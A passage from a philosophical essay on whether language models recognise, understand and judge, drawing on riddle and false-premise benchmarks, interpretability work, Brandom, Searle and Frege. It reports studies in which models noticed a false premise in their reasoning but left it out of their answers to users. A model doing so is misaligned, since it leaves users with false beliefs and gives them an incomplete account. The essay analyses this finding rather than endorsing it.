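If a model has only a signal that the name "Michael Jordan" is familiar, whether it recognises Michael Jordan depends partly on how we use the word "recognise".

Ordinary speech gives some support for saying that a model recognises a known name. A bus passenger can say "I recognise him, but I can't place him" without contradicting himself. Mandler likewise uses "recognising" to mean deciding that something has occurred before, whether or not one can identify it, though he notes that everyday usage is broader. If familiarity is enough for the passenger, it seems unfair to demand more of a model. The known-name features carry information about the names and affect what the model does next, so they are more than a pattern that only a researcher's classifier can find.

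The passenger takes the man to be someone he has met, and he is wrong if the man arrived in the country that morning. It is less clear that the known-name features have anything to do with past encounters. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by whether the model could supply facts about them, so the features may indicate whether the model can retrieve facts about a name rather than whether the name appeared in its training data. The two usually go together, but a name could appear thousands of times in the training data, in lists of signatories for instance, with no facts attached. Testing the features on such names would help settle which they track.

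The passenger also doesn't decide who the man is until his search succeeds. With the invented paper, familiarity led straight to an answer, as if the passenger had said the man was his milkman as soon as he looked familiar.

Specifying what the model recognises resolves much of the disagreement. A familiarity signal is enough to say that it recognises the name, in the thin sense in which the passenger recognises the face. Recognising whose name it is requires something more, which models sometimes have. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays, they found two routes to "basketball". One started from the word "sport" and promoted sports in general, while the other started from features specific to Jordan and promoted basketball. The second route is closer to identification because it connects the name with a fact about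 the man.

### What it takes to recognise a question

Questions can be familiar too, but people who say that a model recognised their question usually mean more than that. The question "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, because Curie won only two, in 1903 and 1911.

A model might recognise this question in the sense that it met the same wording in training. It might also recognise that "When did Curie receive a Nobel Prize for the third time?" poses the same problem in different words. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two questions pose the same problem, since changing "third" to "second" produces a question that has an answer. Thirdly, the model might grasp that the question asks for a year and presupposes a third prize, and it might be able to tell whether it can answer.

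A person can have some of these abilities without the others. A quiz contestant who knows nothing about Curie can grasp the question, including its presupposition, and correctly say that she can't answer it. A historian who knows about both prizes may still say "1911" in haste. They also have different reasons not to give a year. The contestant should say "I don't know" because she lacks information, while the historian should say that there was no third prize.

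### Altered riddles

Changing the problem in a famous question while keeping most of the wording is one way to tell whether a model responds to the wording or to the problem. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and there is no trick because Monday is three days after Friday.

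Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each riddle ten times. They got 84.9 per cent of the originals right and 50.7 per cent of the altered versions, and every model did worse on the altered ones. In 90.8 per cent of their errors on the altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as having a trick when it had none. A hundred adults, who tried six riddles each, got 50.5 per cent of the originals right and 80.5 per cent of the altered versions.

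To test whether memory was involved, the researchers gave each model the first 40 per cent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly, and the models that had memorised more riddles also solved more of the originals. When a model had memorised a riddle better, it was more likely to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) but less likely to solve the altered version (0.76). This is the most convincing result in the study, because if some riddles were simply easier than others, we would expect them to be easier in both versions. It looks as if the models often answered an altered riddle as though it were the original.

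The comparison with people is weaker because the researchers left out the few answers from participants who already knew the riddle. Someone who has told the cowboy riddle many times might also blurt out that Friday is a horse. Extended reasoning might have helped the models detect the change, but they answered without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the large majority of the altered riddles literally, while every other model answered more than a third of them as if they contained a trick.

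A model can ignore a change in a problem without having memorised the original. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes a test of three frontier models on 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out how an unfamiliar language behaves from a few translated examples. After the researchers altered the examples, some of the models' answers were incompatible with the text they were given. The models may have memorised the published solutions, or they may have filled the gaps with patterns from languages common in their training data. The study does not separate these explanations. For the riddles, the recall test makes memory the more likely explanation.

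### False premises

Some questions can't be answered as they stand because they rest on something false or missing. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) tested whether 11 models point this out when users ask for recommendations. They wrote 4,623 faulty requests with the help of language models and gave each one to the tested models with information about the user and the available items. One user wants an alternative to a restaurant because it is closed on Sundays, but the listing gives its Sunday opening hours. This request assumes something false, like the question about Curie's third prize. Another user wants a pocket-sized item that can hold a half-gallon water jug.

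On average, the models pointed out the fault in 51.5 per cent of their final answers. A model could do well on such a test by objecting to everything, so Chen and colleagues also compared 400 of the faulty requests with sound versions of them. The models objected to 49.45 per cent of the faulty requests and 0.55 per cent of the sound ones, so their objections were almost always responses to the fault.

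Seven of the models also made their reasoning available, and this sometimes mentioned faults that the answer did not. Of 31,172 responses with reasoning, 6,625 noted the faulty premise in the reasoning and left it out of the answer. That is about 21 per cent, but Chen and colleagues report a "critique suppression rate" of 0.2691. They divide by the number of responses whose reasoning noted the fault, which must be about 24,600, rather than by all responses:

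suppression rate = (fault noted in the reasoning but not in the answer) ÷ (fault noted in the reasoning)

So when a model's reasoning noted a fault, its answer left the fault out a little over a quarter of the time.

The rate depended heavily on the type of fault. It was 0.12 when a request relied on information the model could not access, such as the reading time of a news article, but 0.73 when the request was underspecified. The breakdown implies that the fault appeared in the reasoning for about 3,600 of the 8,908 responses to underspecified requests, and that 2,644 of these responses then left it out. Most of the remaining responses did not mention the fault at all.

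Not mentioning a fault of this kind isn't always a mistake. In one example, a user asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting and says it must support "my weight and the plates". The catalogue lists a 600-pound limit for one bench and doesn't list a limit for the other. Chen and colleagues count the request as faulty because it doesn't say how much weight the bench must hold, but a good shop assistant might simply recommend the 600-pound bench. Failing to correct the user about the restaurant's opening hours is worse, because it leaves a false belief in place. The overall rate of 0.2691 combines both kinds of omission.

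Three language models assigned the scores. Two human annotators agreed with them on 82.6 per cent of a sample of 500 responses, so small differences in score between models may not mean much.

The gap between reasoning and answer also appears in mathematics. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that o3-mini and o4-mini sometimes noticed contradictory premises in their reasoning, then gave an answer that didn't mention them. The paper describes this as "deciding on behalf of the user". *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divided models' reasoning into steps and checked each step for doubts about whether the question was solvable. When a question lacked a necessary premise, most reasoning models expressed such doubts very early, but they declined to answer in only a small share of their responses.

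A written chain of thought may not reflect everything that produced an answer. Still, it would be odd to say that a model had not recognised a contradiction it states correctly in its reasoning. A test that scored only final answers would count these responses as failures of recognition, though many are failures to tell the user.

### Telling whether one can answer

For some questions, the familiarity of a name is a good guide to whether a model can answer. It works for Wilson Brown, the invented basketball player, because a model that wasn't trained on the name is unlikely to have any information about him. It should fail when the question is what year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize. Her name is very familiar, so a mechanism like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku would push the model towards giving a year, although she won only two.

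Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about treating this mechanism as knowledge of what information the model has, because it may only produce a plausible guess based on the names in the question. In another note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a prompt led a Claude model to play a preschool child, and features for "I don't know" became more active even though the model could retrieve the answer outside that role. Such features can therefore depend on what a character would know as well as on what the model can retrieve.

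Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured directly how strongly models lean towards answering. Before a model writes anything, it assigns every token a score, called a logit, which determines the token's probability. The researchers compared the highest score among tokens that begin an answer, *c*\*, with the highest score among tokens that begin a phrase such as "I don't know", *a*\*:

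Δ = *z*(*c*\*) − *z*(*a*\*)

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. In 97.6 per cent of cases, the sign of Δ matched what the models did next.

The tests covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, while others came with a passage that didn't contain the answer or lacked a document the model needed. Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUC of 0.81. It was still positive for 27 per cent of them, ranging from 11 per cent in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Parts of the network that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the lean towards answering.

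Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these errors are failures of control rather than of knowledge, because the models carry a signal that a question is unanswerable but answer anyway. The AUC alone doesn't establish this, because it shows only that Δ generally differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. In the 27 per cent of cases where the model favoured the wrong choice, the signal may have been weak or missing. Better evidence comes from a small classifier they trained on the activations of the parts involved, which made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than Δ did. Some information about answerability was therefore present in these parts but lost by the time the model produced its scores. Like any probe, though, the classifier had learned from labelled examples how to read that information.

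*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues, more sceptically, that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge and provide little information about whether its answer is true. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to decline questions they had answered falsely. The training carried over poorly to one class of false answers, whose activations varied with the subject of the question. The models declined only 28 per cent of new questions in this class after training on a different class, and 33 per cent after training on this one.

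If that account is right, the Curie question should be especially hard. Asked about a third prize, a model can recall many true facts about Curie, including the years of her two prizes, so its internal state may closely resemble its state before a correct answer. The requests in *RPCBench* are easier in this respect, because the prompt often contains the evidence against a false premise. The wording of the Curie question contains no such evidence, so to notice the mistake, a model has to recall how many prizes she won and compare that number with the one in the question.

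## Understanding: what must be added to a correct response

A model asked about Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize responds correctly if it replies "Marie Curie won only two Nobel Prizes." A correct reply doesn't show that the model understands it, since a recording could play the same sentence at the same moment. Philosophers disagree about what a person who understands a sentence has that the recording lacks. Language models are a hard case because they seem to have some of the proposed ingredients but lack the others.

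### The parrot that says "That's red"

Brandom's parrot, which utters "That's red" whenever a red thing is in view, is the starting point for an argument in four steps:

1. The parrot and a human observer share a reliable disposition to utter "That's red" in the presence of red things.
2. The observer applies the concept *red*, and the parrot does not.
3. So applying a concept takes something more than a reliable response.
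4. What it takes is a practical mastery of what follows from the claim, what would support it and what it excludes.

The observer treats "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured" and as ruling out "That's green". The parrot does none of this. Brandom concludes that the noise means nothing to the parrot, though it may mean something to us, as a reading on a measuring instrument does.

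The parrot and the observer are less alike than the argument's first step suggests. Brandom retells Sellars's story of John, who works in a tie shop and reliably calls green ties green. When the shop gets electric lighting, John finds that some ties he would call green indoors are blue in daylight. He learns to say "It looks green", which expresses the same disposition to call the tie green without claiming that it is green. A parrot under the same lights would go on uttering "That's green". The argument still holds, because it needs only the shared disposition. But the story shows one way understanding can affect behaviour, since John can hold back a response when he has a reason to distrust it.

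Someone might reject the second step and say that the parrot has a simple concept of red, because it sorts things by colour. Brandom replies that if sorting were enough, rusting iron would have concepts too. This is a good reply to that view, but it doesn't show that nothing lies between iron and a human reporter. A dog that looks behind the sofa for its ball seems to do more than iron does when it rusts. Brandom treats the difference between artefacts and animals as inessential for his purposes, so he gives little reason to deny that the dog has concepts of some kind.

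The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the first three. It is a proposal about what the extra ingredient is, and there are other candidates, such as a conscious experience of red. Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, dismisses the answer "awareness" as easy but uninformative, because in this context the word is just another name for understanding. He supports his own answer with an imaginary device that lights up for all and only the things that are "gleeb". Its owner would know which things were gleeb, but not what she was saying about them when she called them that.

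He also borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A pupil with an unimaginative teacher learns to sort arguments into valid and invalid ones, but thinks this is like sorting poems into sonnets and non-sonnets. The pupil doesn't realise that anyone who accepts a valid argument's premises has grounds for accepting its conclusion. He may sort every argument correctly, yet he has missed the point of the distinction. Someone can also know the consequences of a claim without knowing when to make it. For example, they may know that soldiers who are AWOL are liable to arrest but have no idea what makes a soldier AWOL.

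These examples make a strong case that mastery of inferences is necessary for understanding, but they don't show that it is sufficient. A woman blind from birth may know that scarlet things are red, that ripe tomatoes are usually red, and that nothing is red and green all over. It is unclear whether she fully understands "red". The gleebness example doesn't settle this, because the device's owner can do the sorting that the blind woman can't.

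It is also unclear which inferences contribute to a word's meaning. Arai and Tsugawa (2024) discuss an objection by Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* People may infer that an animal is dangerous from the fact that it is a brown cow, but being dangerous is not part of what "brown" and "cow" mean. Arai and Tsugawa reply, following W. V. Quine, that we can't cleanly separate what is true by meaning from what is true because of the facts. They add that language models learn both from text in the same way. But if every accepted inference contributes to meaning, two farmers who disagree about whether brown cows are dangerous also mean slightly different things by "brown cow", which makes it harder to say what they disagree about.

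The most serious difficulty is that mastering inferences may just mean having more dispositions of the kind the parrot already has. Suppose the trainer teaches the parrot to utter "That's coloured" after "That's red", and then thousands of similar pairs. Brandom describes inferential mastery as know-how, the ability to distinguish in practice what follows from what. A large enough set of dispositions might amount to that ability, in which case the parrot and the observer differ only in degree. Brandom, however, thinks inferring requires more than responding to sentences in the right ways.

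### The parrot in reverse

A language model trained only on text is nearly the opposite of Brandom's parrot, which responds to red things but draws no inferences about them. The model can answer correctly that scarlet things are red, that red things are coloured and that a red ball isn't green, and it can do something similar for thousands of other words, but it has never responded to a red thing. The critics who called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021 had this lack of contact with the world in mind. Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue that the slogan, on any plausible reading, doesn't imply a fundamental limit on how a model's words could connect with the world. They add that this doesn't show what current models can do.

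In his essay on Sellars, Brandom calls responses to the world without inferences "blind" and inferences without responses to the world "empty", and says that neither would count as moves in a language. But Brandom (2015), in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, allows that the inferences of abstract algebra and pure set theory need no anchor in perception. One way to combine these remarks is to say that a text-only model might grasp *prime number* without grasping *red*, because only *red* is used to report what we see.

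Whether that is right depends on what counts as an inference. Simonelli (2023), in *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, distinguishes two versions of the view that meaning comes from inference. Both explain the meaning of "The ball is red" through rules for using it. Hyper-inferentialism allows only rules that connect sentences with other sentences, such as the rule that "The ball is red" commits a speaker to "The ball is coloured". Strong inferentialism also allows rules that connect sentences with perception and action, such as the rule that someone who sees a red ball is entitled to claim that the ball is red.

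Arai and Tsugawa suggest that text-only models may fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism, while multimodal models, which also process images or sound, could fit the strong version. They say this difference poses no problem for their interpretation, which can be extended to multimodal models. But it matters a great deal for text-only models, because strong inferentialism implies that they lack part of what gives "red" its meaning, however good their inferences are, whereas hyper-inferentialism does not.

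For a multimodal model, the strong version raises the question of whether a response to an image is a report. Given a photograph, the model can produce the sentence "The ball is red", which seems to be the response the text-only model lacked, but the parrot has that response too. For the sentence to be a report, the model must also connect it to other claims, for instance by taking it back when someone mentions that the photographer used a red filter.

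Brandom describes himself as a strong inferentialist, and most readers agree. Simonelli argues that Brandom's theory is actually hyper-inferentialist, and that this is fortunate because the strong version is circular. The strong version tries to explain the concept *red* through rules of use, but one of those rules mentions seeing something red, so knowing what the rule covers requires already having the concept.

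To account for perception without such a rule, Simonelli uses inferences about what people can see. From "The ball is in front of Ann", "The ball is red" and "The lighting is good", we can infer "Ann sees that the ball is red". A text-only model can draw this conclusion as easily as any other. So if Simonelli is right, the model's lack of eyes may limit what it can find out for itself without depriving its words of meaning. But the charge of circularity applies only to a theory that aims to explain *red* without presupposing it. Someone with a more modest aim can use the word "red" to say that part of understanding it is being able to report red things by sight.

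### Keeping score

Brandom's reply to the example of the parrot with thousands of sentence pairs is that an assertion is a commitment. A speaker who asserts something licenses others to repeat it and takes responsibility for defending it against suitable challenges. People who accept her word can refer challengers back to her. If she cannot defend the assertion, she loses the authority she claimed by making it.

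Brandom describes conversation as a game in which each participant keeps score of the others' commitments and entitlements. When someone asserts *p*, a listener updates the score in three steps:

- The listener adds to her commitments everything that follows from *p*, whether or not she has noticed that it follows.
- The listener adds to her entitlements whatever *p* gives a good reason to believe.
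- The listener removes her entitlement to any claim that is incompatible with her commitments.

Suppose a colleague says "I will work all day tomorrow in my office" and also "I will drive you to the airport tomorrow afternoon". She can make both commitments even though they conflict, but she isn't entitled to either while she holds both. On this account, understanding an assertion means treating it as changing, in a particular way, what everyone is committed and entitled to.

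Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses this account to argue that language models take part in conversation without keeping score. Their answers prompt people to ask for reasons, accept claims and hold someone responsible, but only the people do these things. Fenoglio says models lack a position rather than an ability. Being committed means having a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences of losing your entitlement. In his view, no behaviour could show that a model has this position, and making the model more capable wouldn't help. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems that position.

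If keeping score just means tracking what people have claimed and what conflicts with it, the objection is too strong. When models in the study by Chen and colleagues corrected a user's false premise, they had detected a conflict between two claims and rejected the user's. They often failed to do this, so by this definition they would keep score badly rather than not at all.

Fenoglio can accept this, because he denies models a standing, that of someone whom others can hold responsible. But then his objection has less to do with understanding than it first seemed to. A castaway who finds an old newspaper can understand it even though nobody is around to challenge or sanction him. Fenoglio could reply that the castaway learned his language in a community where people did hold him responsible. That may be how people come to understand, but it doesn't follow that understanding consists in having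 such a standing.

Arai and Tsugawa argue instead that training already gives models something like a place in the practice. On their view, when people rank a model's answers, a low ranking works as a sanction and changes what the model goes on to do. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, replies that correcting a speaker means treating her as answerable for what she said, not only adjusting her behaviour. He uses Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely acting in accordance with one, and holds that models do only the second. Even if low rankings do count as sanctions, a model that only receives them isn't yet keeping score of anyone else.

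A third reply is that participation comes in degrees. Williams and Bayne, whose 2024 paper Sambrotta discusses, compare chatbots to young children, whose early statements are partway to being full assertions. Sambrotta rejects this because he thinks models respond to a different kind of norm, a statistical one about which words occur together. But he is describing what pretraining rewards, and that doesn't settle what a network has learned, as Millière and Buckner point out in discussing the redescription fallacy. A model might learn that scarlet things are red because this improves its predictions. It is harder to say whether the model treats the inference from scarlet to red as correct or only as usual, so that part of Sambrotta's objection remains.

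We can make progress by looking at how a model handles its own commitments. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, took a short answer by Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated it as a set of commitments. Muhammad then pushed the model towards more morally loaded vocabulary, and later asked it to assume an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but Muhammad writes that it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". A case study of one answer tells us little about models in general. The test's advantage over Fenoglio's criterion is that a model could pass or fail it.

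### The room and the octopus

Two well-known arguments are directed at a more basic assumption, that skill with sentences could amount to understanding in the first place.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a rulebook in English and boxes of Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules, which tell him how to match characters by their shapes, and passes out other characters in return. To the people outside, his answers look like those of a native speaker. Searle later set out the argument with three premises:

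1. Programs are formal, which means that they operate on symbols only by virtue of their shape (syntax).
2. Minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.

He concludes that running a program is not sufficient for having a mind. The room is meant to support the third premise, because the man has all the syntax he could need and still doesn't understand Chinese.

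According to the systems reply, any understanding would belong to the whole system, which includes the rulebook and the characters as well as the man. We don't expect a single component of a brain to understand Chinese either. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and still not understand a word. But a computer can run two programs of which only one plays chess, and similarly, one process in the man's head may understand Chinese while another doesn't.

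The systems reply shows that Searle can't infer that the system doesn't understand just because the man doesn't, but it doesn't show that the system does. That depends on the rulebook, which Searle barely describes. If the rulebook listed a stored reply to every possible conversation, as the imaginary machine Blockhead does, the system would be a poor candidate for understanding. It would be a better one if the rulebook had rules for building up a record of who did what in a story and using it to answer new questions.

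*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a thought experiment to make an argument about models that learn from text alone. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It does well with small talk until the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

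Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions, *E*, and the communicative intents, *I*, that speakers use them to express:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Intents are about something outside language, such as a bear. A system trained only on form has access to expressions but never to intents, so Bender and Koller think it cannot learn how the two are related. They allow that a system with other kinds of data might learn meaning to some extent.

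When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an early language model, a plea for help like the one about the bear, they got nothing useful. Chatbots today answer such messages with sensible advice. This doesn't refute the argument, because the octopus had read only the chat of two islanders, while a modern model has trained on a large amount of text about bears, and in many cases on images and human feedback too. But we can no longer tell the octopus from the islander by whether its answers are helpful. The argument now rests on the step from "the system sees only expressions" to "the system can't learn what they are about". That step is doubtful, because what people write depends partly on how the world is, so their text carries information about it.

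### Inherited reference and conceptual role

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen question whether a speaker needs any contact with a thing to refer to it, drawing on Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because he belonged to a community in which the word refers to them. We can likewise refer to people who died centuries ago because others have passed down their names. A model is trained on words that people used to refer to things, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer too. Marks in the sand that ants happened to trace would have no such history, even if they spelled "elm".

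Kripke thought that anyone who takes over a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain. On this view, whether a model's words refer depends partly on whether it has such an intention, or something that does the same job. Even if its words do refer, that answers only part of Bender and Koller's challenge. Putnam could refer to elms while knowing very little about them, so being able to refer to something isn't the same as understanding it well.

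Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role, or how it relates to other concepts. Many meaningful words refer to nothing that exists, or to things no one could point at. On this view, a model's training data and objective don't settle whether it grasps a meaning, so we have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. This resembles Brandom's inferentialism, but Brandom locates roles in a social practice with standards of correctness, while Piantadosi and Hill locate them inside a single system.

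Conceptual role has its own weakness, because a pattern of relations may fit more than one subject matter. If two sets of objects stood in all the same relations, the roles alone wouldn't determine which set the words were about. Inherited reference could fill this gap by connecting the words to the things their human users were talking about. The two accounts therefore work better together, with the community fixing what "elm" refers to and the model's internal organisation determining how much the model grasps about elms.

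### Three tiers

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for the kind of internal organisation that such an account requires. They treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three tiers by what a model connects. In a later revision, they present the findings more cautiously, as evidence of internal organisation that can support something like understanding.

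The first tier, conceptual understanding, requires a model to connect different appearances of the same thing. The evidence comes from features like those that respond to familiar names. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When they amplified the feature, the model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects.

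Brandom would not count this feature's activity alone as understanding, because a feature that responds to everything to do with the bridge is much like the gleebness device. The effect of amplifying the feature is more relevant, since it shows that the feature influences what the model writes next. But bringing up the bridge at every opportunity is far from mastering what follows from a claim about it.

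For the second tier, understanding the state of the world, a model has to connect features as the facts require and keep up with changes. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Although its training data contained only lists of moves, the researchers could use probes to read the state of each square from its activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that would be legal on that board. This meets both earlier conditions for representation, because the activations carried information about the board and the network used it.

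The third tier is principled understanding, where a single mechanism replaces a collection of memorised facts. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, so that 112 + 3 gives 2. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After much more training, it could do sums it had not seen. Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to represent each number as a rotation around a circle and to combine the rotations using identities such as

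cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. A full turn of the circle brings the network back to where it started, just as 113 hours do on the clock, so the same method works for every sum.

The evidence for the higher tiers is less representative of chatbots. The bridge feature comes from a large commercial model, but Othello-GPT and the clock network were small and learned one task each. These two show that training on prediction can produce such mechanisms, but not how often a large model uses a general method when it could use a simpler one.

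Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that large models run many different mechanisms in parallel. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. The model combined the two results to get 95. A model may also have a memorised answer, a rule of thumb and a general method for the same problem, and details of the prompt can affect which one determines the output.

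This would help explain why models that solve a problem in one form often fail when it changes slightly. A model that answers an altered riddle as if it were the original may be able to work out the literal answer but give the memorised one instead. Most people remember seven times eight but calculate 17 times 48, so mixing recall and calculation doesn't by itself show that models lack understanding. But it does make a single correct answer weak evidence of which mechanism produced it.

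### Degrees, or a further ingredient

Brandom says that grasping a concept is "not an all-or-none affair". His example is a metallurgist who understands *tellurium* better than he does because she has mastered more of the inferences that involve it. Beckmann and Queloz's tiers also allow a model to understand some things better than others, and in different ways. By contrast, Fenoglio and Searle think that language models lack something that no improvement of this kind would supply.

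These views are compatible up to a point. Understanding could come in degrees, but only among those who have the further ingredient. On Brandom's account, for example, a parrot has no grasp of *red* at all, while people grasp it more or less well. The disagreement is over whether such an ingredient exists and what it is. If it is a position in a practice where others hold us responsible, it seems more like a driving licence than the ability to drive. An unlicensed driver may drive very well, so pointing out that he has no licence doesn't show that he can't drive.

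Conscious experience is the other main candidate. Searle later argued that intentional states depend on consciousness. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Understanding without Consciousness*, reject the assumption that understanding requires conscious experience, and separate the structure of meaning from our conscious access to it. Sambrotta cites a similar proposal in Simonelli's 2026 paper, *Sapience without sentience*. It seems that someone could know everything that follows from "This is red" and still lack something that sighted people have. But that may be the experience of red rather than an understanding of the claim, and no obvious experience goes with *prime number* or *begging the question*.

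In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton asks whether a model that produces "The capital of France is Paris" has said anything, and traces much of the disagreement to rival theories of meaning rather than to facts about models. This is true of disagreement over whether understanding requires a further ingredient, but less true of disagreement over degrees of understanding, because anyone can check how far a model's grasp of a concept extends. If a model labels "He is honest, because he says so himself" as begging the question, we can also ask it whether the argument gives someone who doubts the man's honesty any reason to trust him. If it says yes, it understands the label about as well as Dummett's pupil understands validity.

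## Judging: settling whether something is so

Someone can understand what would make an argument beg the question without having decided whether the argument in front of them does. Judging that it does means settling the matter and standing by the verdict, while accepting that a good enough reason could overturn it.

### Considering, judging and asserting

The logician Gottlob Frege, in his 1918 essay *Thoughts*, distinguished grasping a thought, judging it to be true, and asserting it. "Does this argument beg the question?" and "This argument begs the question" express the same thought, but someone who asks the question has only grasped it. Frege observed that research often starts with such a question and reaches a judgement after investigation. Someone can make a judgement without asserting it, as when a detective works out who the murderer is and tells nobody. An actor who cries "The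 house is on fire!" on stage understands the sentence and says it without believing or asserting it.

The distinction between content (what a sentence means) and force (what a speaker does with it) matters in logic too. Take the argument "If he is honest, he will return the wallet. He is honest. So he will return the wallet." The conclusion follows only if "he is honest" means the same both times. But the speaker doesn't claim that he is honest until the second sentence, so making the claim can't be part of what the words mean. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, counts this distinction among the lessons about concepts that Frege taught.

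We can put a thing in a class without judging that it belongs there. Someone who says "If this argument is circular, the editor will reject it" applies the word "circular" to the argument but leaves open whether it is circular. This counts against an older tradition, going back to Aristotle, that Brandom also describes. It treated thinking as classifying, so that to judge that Socrates is human is to put Socrates in the class of humans. If classifying isn't enough for judging, the fact that a spam filter sorts messages into a folder doesn't settle whether it judges anything to be so.

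A language model's reply "Yes, it begs the question" doesn't by itself show that the model has judged anything, because the model could produce the same words while translating a sentence from German or writing a lawyer's lines in a play.

### No rule for applying rules

Immanuel Kant used "judgement" for something slightly different, the skill of telling whether a case falls under a rule. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that no rule can supply this skill. Suppose we give a student the rule that an argument begs the question if it assumes what it is supposed to prove. She still has to tell whether "He is honest, because he says so himself" assumes that the man is honest. We could add a second rule, that an argument assumes its conclusion if only someone who already accepted the conclusion would accept the premises. But she would then have to tell whether this argument fits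 the second rule, and a third rule would leave her with the same kind of problem. At some point she has to apply a rule without consulting another one. Kant concluded that people can practise this skill but nobody can teach it to them as a doctrine. He remarked that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them.

If applying a rule always required another rule, people couldn't judge either, so Kant's regress doesn't show that a rule-following computer can't judge. In people the regress stops at a trained ability, and the same could be true of a network, which doesn't look up instructions for using its weights. Kant's argument is more troubling for programmers who try to write down in advance how a machine should handle every case. He thought that examples sharpen judgement, and language models learn from examples. In the fallacy experiment by Papadopulos and colleagues,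 patterns drawn from worked examples also helped models more than definitions did.

Still, a thermostat also responds to cases without consulting a rule. The regress shows that the skill is something other than knowing rules, but it doesn't show which systems have the skill. A system with little of it can still judge in Frege's sense, since a bad judge of character still judges people but gets them wrong. A model's mistakes about circular arguments therefore don't show that it never judges. The three arguments below are other attempts to show that models never judge.

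### The argument from commitment

Brandom counts as commitments not only our assertions but also the beliefs we express when we assert something sincerely. This suggests an argument against judging in language models:

1. To judge that something is so is to become responsible for the claim, which includes being bound to give up whatever conflicts with it.
2. Nobody can be bound in this way by a commitment that disappears when the conversation ends.
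3. A language model carries nothing from one conversation to the next.
4. So a language model doesn't judge.

The third step is true of a bare model, whose weights don't change when people use it. It is less true of chat assistants that save notes from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. The second step is weaker than the third. A man with amnesia who forgets everything within minutes can still judge that it is raining. While he remembers the rain, he is obliged to stop telling people that the ground is dry. A model's earlier statements likewise remain in the text it is processing until the conversation ends, so a later statement can conflict with them and the model can withdraw either one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) write in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that philosophers agree much less about how beliefs at different times should fit together than about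 how beliefs at one time should.

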